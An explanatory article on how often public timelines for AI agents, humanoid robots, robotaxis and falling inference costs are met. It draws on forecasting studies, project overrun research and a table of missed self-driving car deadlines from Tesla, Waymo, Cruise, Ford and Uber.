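# How reliable are announced timelines for AI agents, robots and cheaper AI?

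## What is an announced timeline, and when has it been met?

An announced timeline is a public statement by a maker, or someone speaking for it, that a product, ability, quantity or price will arrive by a given time. AI companies make many such statements about software, vehicles, machines and what AI will cost to use. Customers plan purchases around these timelines, and investors use them to value companies. Whether they deserve that trust depends on whether they are met. A timeline is met when the announced thing happens, in the announced scope, by the announced date.

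Most of the promises are about a few products. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape so that it can work in places built for people. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Promises about cost mostly concern inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. Sellers usually price inference by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

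### Four kinds of announcement

A release date is the day, quarter or year when people will be able to buy or use something. It is the easiest kind of timeline to check if the announcement also specifies who can use the product and where. A production quantity adds a number, such as how many robots a maker will build by the end of the year, and the maker can meet it in part.

Other announcements give a year by which AI will have some ability, such as writing publishable mathematics or driving without supervision, whether or not anyone sells a product that does so. Someone has to choose a test for the ability before such a timeline can be judged, and that choice often determines whether the timeline counts as met.

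Unlike other announced timelines, a rate of cost decline ("tenfold a year") has no single date, and its meaning depends on which price the speaker means. One product's price per token may stay the same while a cheaper rival matches its quality. Researchers therefore track the fixed-ability price, which is the lowest price at which some model reaches a given test score, or build a hedonic index, which uses regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. A user may care more about the cost per task, which also depends on how many tokens the task takes. If the price per token halves and the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

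Many announcements combine these. A promise of 10,000 household robots next year that can cook dinner contains a date, a quantity and an ability. The maker may achieve one without the others, so it is better to grade each part separately.

### Commitments, targets and hopes

A firm commitment states what will be delivered and when, without conditions. A target is what the maker is working toward, and a hope is what the speaker thinks possible. A hedged remark includes a qualifier such as "might" or "if all goes well". Speakers switch between these, sometimes within a sentence, and other people tend to leave out the hedge when they repeat the date.

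American securities law gives companies a reason to hedge. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a "forward-looking statement" includes management's plans and objectives for its products. With some exceptions, investors who sue a publicly reporting company over such a statement will lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. The company has no duty to update the statement. A standard warning beside a date is therefore weak evidence of how confident the speaker was.

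Whether a timeline is a promise or an opinion mattered in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a federal appeal in the Ninth Circuit over self-driving cars. Two employee funds had sued Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, over statements made from 2019 to 2023, eight of them about timing. The judges held that at least four of the eight were clearly opinions, and that the funds had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved them. Nor had the funds adequately alleged that the others were false. In an earlier suit over whether Tesla had misled customers about self-driving, the company's lawyers argued that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud" (Electrek, 2022).

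That may well be right as law, but the courts were asking about honesty, and a sincere opinion can still be five years late. To judge reliability, it makes sense to grade hopes as well as commitments, but to count them separately. Each statement is best classified by the words the speaker used at the time, because a maker's later description of an old promise is likely to be softer.

Checking the original wording can also make a forecaster look better. Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous early AI predictions to their sources. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and this became one of the most quoted examples of early hype. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face service, so it is doubtful that he was forecasting human-level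 AI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article made at least one basic error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

Some speakers give a probability that an event will happen by the announced date. A single miss then proves little about how well they forecast, because someone who gives each of many events an 80% chance expects one in five not to happen. It takes many such forecasts to judge a speaker's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

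### Three ways to score an announcement

Suppose a company announces that it will deliver 10,000 robots within 12 months. By the deadline it has delivered 1,000. It delivers the ten-thousandth in month 30.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Met or missed at the deadline | 1,000 is fewer than 10,000 | Missed |
| Share of the announced quantity delivered by the deadline | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
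| Slip factor (time taken divided by time announced) | 30 months / 12 months | 2.5 |

Met-or-missed is the hardest score to manipulate, but it also discards the most information. A rival that delivered 9,900 of 10,000 robots by month 12 and the last hundred in month 13 would also score a miss, even though its share would be 99% and its slip factor about 1.1.

The slip factor is unknown until the product arrives. In month 24, an observer of the first company could say only that its slip factor would be more than 2. A project that is abandoned never gets a slip factor. Averaging only over finished products therefore understates how late projects run, because it leaves out abandoned projects and long delays that haven't ended.

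Still, the slip factor separates predictions that come true late from those that never come true, which a grade of "missed" does not. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following twelve months. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction still counts as a miss, with a slip factor of at most about four.

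Forecasters who write out a whole trajectory sometimes report a pace instead, which is roughly the inverse of the slip factor. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, forecast how AI would develop through 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which corresponds to a slip factor of about 1.5 if the pace holds. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%, or a slip factor between 1.1 and 1.4. These estimates depend a good deal on the averaging method. The 65% figure is weighted by category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of them about computing power, gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

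Progress toward an announced rate of cost decline is better measured proportionally than in dollars, because the announcement was about a rate. Say a company announces that a price of $10 per million tokens will fall tenfold in a year, to $1, and after a year the price is $4. In dollars, two thirds of the promised fall has happened ($6 out of $9), but in proportional terms only 40% has, because log(10/4) / log(10) ≈ 0.40. If the price keeps falling at the observed rate, it will reach $1 about 30 months after the announcement, so the slip factor is again 2.5.

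### What distorts a count

People often can't agree on whether a predicted advance has happened. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August post on the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, reviewed ten predictions its author had made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. One was that AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples, and the author considered the prediction fulfilled. Several people disagreed because they doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided. Nobody disputed the mathematics, but they disagreed about what "write a paper" had meant in January. The author ended up calling the result ambiguous, though "beaten in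 spirit".

The word "agent" causes the same kind of trouble on a larger scale. Researchers at Cambridge, MIT and several other universities survey such systems in the AI Agent Index. For the 2024 edition, they wrote that the term had no agreed definition, and they listed 67 agents in the index's *Further Details*. For 2025 they tightened the entry conditions. A system now had to work with little human oversight, plan toward complex goals (with at least three tool calls of its own), act directly on its surroundings through tools, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be prominent and publicly available. The index shrank to 30 systems, though agents had hardly become rarer, given that 24 of the 30 were released or received major upgrades in 2024 and 2025. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposed describing systems along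 several scales, including autonomy and goal complexity, instead of labeling them as agents or not. Until something like that is widely adopted, a company that promises a certain number of agents can reach that number by choosing what to count.

Makers can also appear to meet a date by delivering less than they announced. Suppose a firm promises a home robot to any buyer in the country and, on the announced day, sends 50 robots steered by remote operators to its own employees. The firm has missed its date, though the press will call it a launch, because the scope was part of the announcement. Real announcements are seldom worded so clearly. Musk described Tesla's software as "capable of zero intervention drives", which a casual listener might take to mean a car that needs no driver. The Ninth Circuit read it more narrowly, noting that Musk had also said he still had to intervene.

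Some graders add a middle grade for half-met predictions. The State of AI Report grades a prediction as "partial" if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company behind it. This is reasonable, but the success rate then depends on how one counts the partials. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, the report graded two as hits, five as partials and three as misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count for nothing, 45% if they count half, and 70% if they count in full.

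Definitions can also change after a forecast is made. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people forecast the year's developments. One question was whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would raise its own rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median answer was a 40% chance, but OpenAI dropped the category from its risk framework in April, so the question was never resolved. Scorers can't prevent such changes, but they can leave the original text unchanged. In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks copied out his year-old predictions with the original comments and added his verdicts in a new column.

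A subtler error is to score predictions before their deadline has passed. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence judged two of the ten predictions for 2026 to be clearly fulfilled: AI could solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and could play a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old. The others were probable, unclear or still open. A success rate of 20% would treat all of those as failures. Counting only the settled predictions would give 100%, which is also misleading, because a prediction that AI will do something by December can come true in August but can hardly fail before December is over. An early count of settled predictions will therefore consist almost entirely of successes. The fair procedure is to count the whole batch after its deadline has passed.

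Pending cases should be counted separately. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) does roughly this for a well-known essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It lists three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Predictions that are on track have not yet been met, so the essay's success rate is still unknown.

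### Why a list of misses gives no failure rate

The failure rate is the number of missed announcements divided by the number of all announcements whose deadlines have passed. Collections of embarrassing predictions include only the misses, so they can't give a failure rate on their own.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a web page with no named author, lists 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025, all with deadlines that had passed by late August 2026. It includes only predictions that missed, so it cannot show how often predictions fail. The failure rate would be 88% if those 30 people made 50 dated predictions between them, and 10% if they made 440. Even the number of misses depends on how they are counted, since another version of the list, which allows one prediction per person, has 29 entries. Keenable lists a single failed prediction by Brooks,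 whose own scorecard has three tables of predictions, with dates running to 2050.

Lists of successes have the same defect. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes only that publication's best predictions, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The publication's complete record covers 78 predictions since 2018. Its authors have graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, and nine are still open. Of the graded predictions, 48% were full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials.

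Even this 48% is weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises. The people who made the predictions also grade them, though they publish a reason for each verdict, and they deliberately pick events that would be unusual. They are also mostly predicting what other people will do, while a company announcing its own product controls part of the outcome and has something to sell. A forecaster needs a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. Those cases, called the reference class, have to resemble the announcement. For a maker's launch date, the reference class should be past launch dates from makers, collected without regard to whether they were met.

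## How reliable are technology dates and cost forecasts outside AI?

Few researchers have checked makers' launch dates in bulk. Those who did found that between a quarter and a half of the products came out roughly on time. Studies of general technology forecasts are more common, and the hit rates they report range from 14% to 76%. Much of that range seems to come from how researchers chose and scored the forecasts.

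### Product dates

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied 123 important software products that firms had announced before release between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47% came out more than three months late. The other 53% include products that were up to three months late. The sample also appears to leave out the worst cases, which are products that never came out.

The consultancy Standish Group reported in 1995 that 84% of the about 8,000 American software projects it surveyed failed to finish on time, on budget and with every planned feature. A project that shipped on the promised day without one minor feature would count toward the 84%, so the figure is not the share of projects that were late. More than 30% of the projects were cancelled.

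Crowdfunding gives a cleaner test. On sites such as Kickstarter, makers name a delivery date and take customers' money for a product that doesn't exist yet. *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) examined 471 funded design and technology projects that had promised delivery before July 2012. It established the outcome of 381, of which only 24.9% had delivered on time.

The 247 projects that had delivered goods were 1.28 months late on average. Mollick also gives an average delay to date of 2.4 months for 126 delayed projects. These are probably the third of the sample that had not delivered, since 126 is 33% of 381. If so, their delays were still growing when Mollick stopped counting. Mollick does not report how much time the makers had originally allowed themselves, which is needed to calculate slip factors. A month's delay is a slip factor of 1.5 on a two-month promise but about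 1.1 on a one-year promise.

Very few makers took the money and disappeared. Three projects had issued refunds and eleven had apparently stopped answering their backers, together about 3.6%. Mollick's later *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* surveyed 47,188 backers and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never deliver (possible range 5% to 14%). Combining the two results gives a rough base rate for a small maker with a new product: one in four delivers on time, about two in three deliver late, and one in eleven never delivers.

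Tran and Lee, in *Characteristics of On-Time and Late Reward Delivery Projects*, cite a Kickstarter figure that looks much better: only 35% of backers did not get their rewards on time. The mix of products doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Mollick also checked 200 projects in categories such as film and food and found just 23.4% on time. Perhaps the gap comes from who decided what was late. Mollick's assistants compared dates, whereas a backer may not count a delay of a few weeks as late.

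Popularity made delays worse. At any given time, a project that had raised ten times its goal was half as likely to deliver as one that had just reached its goal. In interviews with CNNMoney, the makers of the 50 best-funded projects of 2012 blamed delays on manufacturing trouble, shipping, certification and changes in scale or scope.

### Large projects

Governments and companies usually set a budget and schedule before starting a large project, and they keep records, so the data on overruns are better than the data on launch dates. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large projects, has collected a lot of the overrun data.

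*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made when they were approved. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. Rail projects ran over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34% and roads by 20%. The overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that many of the estimates were dishonest, because honest forecasters should have learned from past errors in that time.

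Schedules are less reliable than budgets. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. About 48% kept to their budget, but only 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, so more than four in five of the projects within budget were late.

Some projects also go much further over budget and schedule than the average. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But in the worst one-sixth of projects, costs overran by 200% on average and schedules by almost 70%, a slip factor of about 1.7. A customer who adds the average delay to an announced date may still wait much longer than planned if the project is one of these.

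### General forecasts of technology

Most people who make long-range technology forecasts have no product to deliver. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The panel judged about 45% accurate. It gave high ratings to satellite broadcasts to home receivers and very low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

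Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found them overconfident even on a milder reading, in which they thought most of the innovations likely but not certain.

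*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, were associated with accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than qualitative ones. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. The group later extended the work to 1,055 verified forecasts. Short-term forecasts and those based on numerical trends again did better, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

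Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, then asked the group to repeat the exercise with forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and covered other subjects as well as technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents. Of the 128 about technology, 37% succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts based on quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so the 16% may reflect that report more than the method. Some of the report's wording was so vague that its forecast of a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers in 1984 seemed to describe the bazooka, which the army had introduced by 1942.

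The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 predictions about 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for predictions about sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for those about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright had found a similar split, with about 80% accuracy in computers and communication and no more than about 50% in any other field. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling, and its capabilities rising, along steady trends.

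### Why the hit rates disagree

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technology forecasts for 2000, made in 1967 | Eight experts judged on average that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, mostly under 20 years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
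| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, at least 10 years ahead | Same 30% rule | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020, from the 1990s | Technology available anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% |

Different judges can score the same forecasts differently. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by the low marks for Kahn and Wiener, because he and his colleagues had found their own forecasts to be about 67% accurate. He graded the 100 items himself, trying to be strict, and judged 49% accurate. Another 25% were close, so a more lenient grader could have reported 74%. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book, which may not all be from the list of 100, and counted 12 (38%) as successes.

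The 30% rule is unusual because it effectively requires a slip factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so the allowed error grows with the horizon. A two-year forecast can be off by about seven months and a twenty-year forecast by six years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) includes a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The prediction missed its deadline but would pass the 30% rule, which allows it more than eight years either way. The rule also fails an event that happens much too early, which customers waiting for a product would rarely object to.

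Long horizons probably do hurt accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Fye and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply, to 14%, while Mullins applied the same rule to different documents and found rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Some of the stability in Mullins's results may come from the widening window.

Researchers leave out many vague forecasts, so the published hit rates describe only the forecasts that someone could check. Those that remain can still be loose enough for a generous judge to count them as correct. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. He also points out that hit rates mean little without some measure of how hard the forecasts were, because anyone can score well by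 predicting easy things. Fye's group and Mullins compared their results with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing.

Kott and Perconti set a fairly low bar. They counted a technology as available if any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, offered it for sale or was using it experimentally. But they also removed qualifiers such as "it is possible", which made the forecasts bolder than the originals, and they published in 2018, when some forecasts they scored as failures still had two years to come true. The result also depends on the scoring rule. By their own count, 59 of the 81 forecasts (73%) pass if a forecast has to score above 0.5, and 89% pass if it only has to have pointed to a research area that is still promising.

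None of these general studies covers anything closely resembling a company's statement about its own product, because a company has to deliver the product itself to particular customers. A working prototype in another country's laboratory helps little. Mollick's Kickstarter makers are the nearest match, though most were small and inexperienced. The software firms studied by Bayus, Jain and Rao are a better match for an established company, and Flyvbjerg's projects are a better match for a new factory or large installation. The general forecasts are more useful for claims that machines will have some ability by a certain year. For such claims up to ten years ahead, 38–39% is a reasonable starting point, though that figure includes events up to 30% late.

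Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were more accurate about timing. An engineer's opinion may therefore deserve more trust on whether a product will work than on when it will.

### Forecasts of energy costs

Experts have sometimes been too pessimistic about costs. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of predicting the cost of energy technologies. One was to ask experts for a range of likely future costs, and the other was to fit a simple model to past data. Some models followed Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Others followed a version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

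They used each model to generate forecasts from various past years, using only the data available then. They then compared these forecasts and the experts' earlier answers with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it.

The experts mostly overestimated future costs. The models did too, for almost all of the technologies, but by less. Meng and colleagues thought the likely reason was that government policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data could not show. Those changes affected several technologies at once, so the six cases are not independent tests, and the result may not apply to an industry without similar support.

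Flyvbjerg's overruns are compatible with this because he compared single projects with their own budgets, while Meng and colleagues followed the cost of a technology across an industry. Solar panels can get cheaper every year while a particular power station goes far over budget. Overruns also vary by technology. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, solar projects ran about 1% over budget on average, against 120% for nuclear plants. They attribute this largely to modularity, since the builders of a solar farm install the same small unit thousands of times and get better at it.

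A maker's launch date therefore deserves a substantial discount, while a claim that a price will keep falling along a well-measured trend may need little or none. The price claim does still need a realistic error range.

### Why makers' dates run late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. Makers' own dates are clearly more often too early. Part of this difference may not be real, because the comparison leaves out forecasts of things that never happened. But unlike most outsiders, people who forecast their own work are too optimistic about their plans and often gain from naming an early date.

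The first problem is what Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. It is people's tendency to expect their own tasks to go smoothly even when they know that similar tasks have usually run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, a slip factor of about 1.6, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even their estimates for the case in which everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days.

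In the same paper's further experiments, people making predictions thought mostly about their plan for the task and hardly at all about how long earlier tasks had taken, which suggests why they were too optimistic. Remembering past delays was not much help by itself, because people explained each one away as a special case. The bias disappeared when the experimenters made them connect their past experience to the current task. Outside observers, by contrast, tended to predict that the work would take longer than it did.

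A company often has much more to gain than a student from announcing an early date. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that may falsely announce a product to deter rivals from developing their own. An announcement can also persuade customers to wait for the promised product instead of buying a competitor's. In an antitrust suit that ran from 1969 to 1982, the American government accused IBM of announcing computers early for this reason. The government dropped the case, so no court ruled on the accusation.

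But announcing a product early can also reduce a firm's own sales, because customers who wait for the new product stop buying the current one. *Vaporware* (2008) weighs the two effects in a mathematical model and concludes that a misleading announcement is profitable only for a firm with a low market share and a new product that is much better than the old. This contradicts the common view that dominant firms are the main offenders. By this logic, a newcomer has the most reason to exaggerate because it has no current sales to lose.

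Reputation is another restraint. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in an article also called *Vaporware*, treated announcements as "cheap talk", meaning statements that a firm can make freely and isn't bound by. In their model, an announcement can still carry some information about the product's quality when the firm cares about its reputation. Investors can also punish lateness. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that, among 101 firms that had missed a product deadline, news of the delay cut market value by 5.25% on average. That gives listed companies a reason to be cautious, at least about dates that investors take seriously.

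It is hard to establish how much of the lateness is deliberate. Bayus, Jain and Rao thought some of it was deliberate in their software sample. Mollick considered whether Kickstarter makers overpromise to raise money. CNNMoney found no evidence of this in its interviews, but makers who had overpromised would be unlikely to admit it to a reporter. Flyvbjerg suspects deliberate underestimates in public works, where projects compete for the same funds and the one that looks cheapest and quickest tends to win approval.

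Press coverage can also skew reported dates early, even if nobody exaggerates, because a bold date makes a better story than a cautious one. Suppose ten companies are working on the same kind of product, each makes an unbiased estimate of when the first one will go on sale, and the estimates typically miss by about a year in either direction. The earliest estimate will be about a year and a half too early on average, and it is the one most likely to become a headline. Similarly, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the political experts whom the media consulted most were also more overconfident.

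### Do ambitious dates speed up the work?

Some managers defend setting dates that they expect to miss. They argue that work expands to fill the time available, so a team that aims for two years and takes four may still finish before a team that plans for five years and uses all of them. A company that sets dates this way may be late every time and still be faster than its rivals.

The Moon landing is the usual historical example of a technology deadline that was met. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. But NASA had an enormous budget, and other Moon deadlines have been missed. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of returning Americans to the Moon by 2020, but his successor cancelled the programme in 2010.

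Experiments support part of the defence. Aronson and Gerard (1966), in *Beyond Parkinson's Law*, gave people either 5 or 15 minutes for a task that needed about 5. Those given 15 minutes then took longer on a second task with no time limit. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on Time*, led people to predict earlier or later completion dates. Earlier predictions led to earlier completion if the task fitted into a single sitting. For tasks that needed several sessions, which are much more like product development, people with early predictions started sooner but did not finish sooner.

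Wanting to finish quickly can make forecasts worse. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found that people with a financial reason to finish early made more optimistic predictions, which were further from the actual outcome.

The evidence from real software work is mixed. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, studied projects at one large technology company. Development was faster under moderate budget pressure and slower under heavy budget pressure. Nan and Harter expected the same pattern for schedule pressure but did not find it.

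So a demanding date may well help some teams. That would justify using one inside the company, but it doesn't make the date a good forecast for anyone outside. A customer deciding whether to wait needs to know when the product will probably arrive. The company could give its engineers one date and its customers a later one.

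## How late were self-driving cars?

Carmakers and technology companies made many promises about driverless cars between 2015 and 2020, and nearly all of the deadlines have passed. The companies met none of the best-known deadlines. Some later delivered something close to what they had announced, but took two to eight times as long as they had predicted, and others gave up.

### The promises

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 4 a car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city in fair weather, and nobody has to be ready to take over. Level 5 removes the limits. Most of the promises below amount to level 4.

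| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service | 2021 | Abandoned. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving company, in October 2022 | None |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed. A Tesla owner reported a similar trip, ending in South Carolina, at the end of 2025 | About 8, if the owner's trip counts |
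| John Krafcik, Waymo, November 2017 | Members of the public will ride in cars with nobody in the driver's seat | Within a few months | Late. Selected riders did so in 2019, and Waymo opened the service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | 4 to 6, if "a few months" means six |
| General Motors, for its subsidiary Cruise, November 2017 | A commercial robotaxi service, at scale, in dense cities | 2019 | Late, then abandoned. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and GM ended the work in December 2024 | 2.2 for the launch, none for the scale |
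| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving cars in real service, beyond testing | Mid-2019 | Abandoned. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 | None |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars for Waymo in the first two years of production | About 2022 | Missed. Waymo had about 1,500 in May 2025 and had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar | None |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla had none at the deadline and about 1,300 in December 2026 | Already 4.5 |

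Some of these companies launched a service near the promised date, but it offered less than promised. In December 2018 Waymo opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix, but with employees behind the wheel, so it was not what Krafcik had described. The Jaguar figure of "up to 20,000" was a maximum from the start. Uber's plan went wrong within two months, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

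Musk's million robotaxis were supposed to be customers' own cars. After a software update from Tesla, owners could rent out their cars when they weren't using them. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that many of the older cars would need a new computer first. Tesla's current service instead uses a much smaller number of company-owned cars. Musk's deadlines also stayed no more than about two years away. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. Ten months later he said the coast-to-coast drive would happen within 14 months, and in 2019 he said the million robotaxis would arrive within 20 months.

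These promises are famous partly because they failed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a fairer sample, a chart of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. The chart apparently dates from that year, before anyone knew the outcomes. Eighteen of the predictions were for 2025 or earlier, and Brooks found that none had come true on time.

If the 18 timelines were independent, a true success rate above about 15% would give such a result less than a 5% chance. But they were far from independent, since all of them relied on the same technology maturing at the same time. The misses are closer to one big error shared by an industry than to 18 separate errors.

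### What arrived

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not fully open about the incident. GM, which owned Cruise, suspended the service that autumn and never restarted it.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs its cars without staff in them and has grown steadily since its 2020 opening. In August 2025 it had about 1,800 cars in five cities, according to estimates that Brooks cites. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) and was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

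Waymo's recent promises about cities have been much more reliable than its early ones. It named Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened both. For 2026 it named Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and all five were running by 1 September, according to a city-by-city list in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at about the same time. Waymo had also named Washington and London for 2026, but neither had opened by the start of September.

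A fleet can grow without giving more rides. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) compared California's data for the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no passenger aboard. A pause in freeway driving that lasted until late July may partly explain this. September was still a record month, at about 357,000 rides a week.

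Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October, Musk said it would have 500 cars in the city by the end of the year. By November he was saying only that the fleet would double, which Brooks took to mean 60. Musk had also wanted to reach six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and Tesla opened a comparable service in none of them. (It did sell rides around San Francisco, with an employee in the driver's seat.)

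Tesla moved much faster in 2026. James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor on board by late July and more than a million by 3 September. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without any monitors in August. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that a crowd-sourced tracker listed more than 1,300 vehicles by 2 December, most of them in Texas and Florida. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas.

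In April 2019 Musk also said he was very confident that Tesla would have some robotaxis in 2020. The slip factor for that more modest claim is about 3.6 if the monitored service of June 2025 counts, and at most 4.3 if only cars with no employee inside count.

Fleet counts depend on the method. Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its register in late November, but riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

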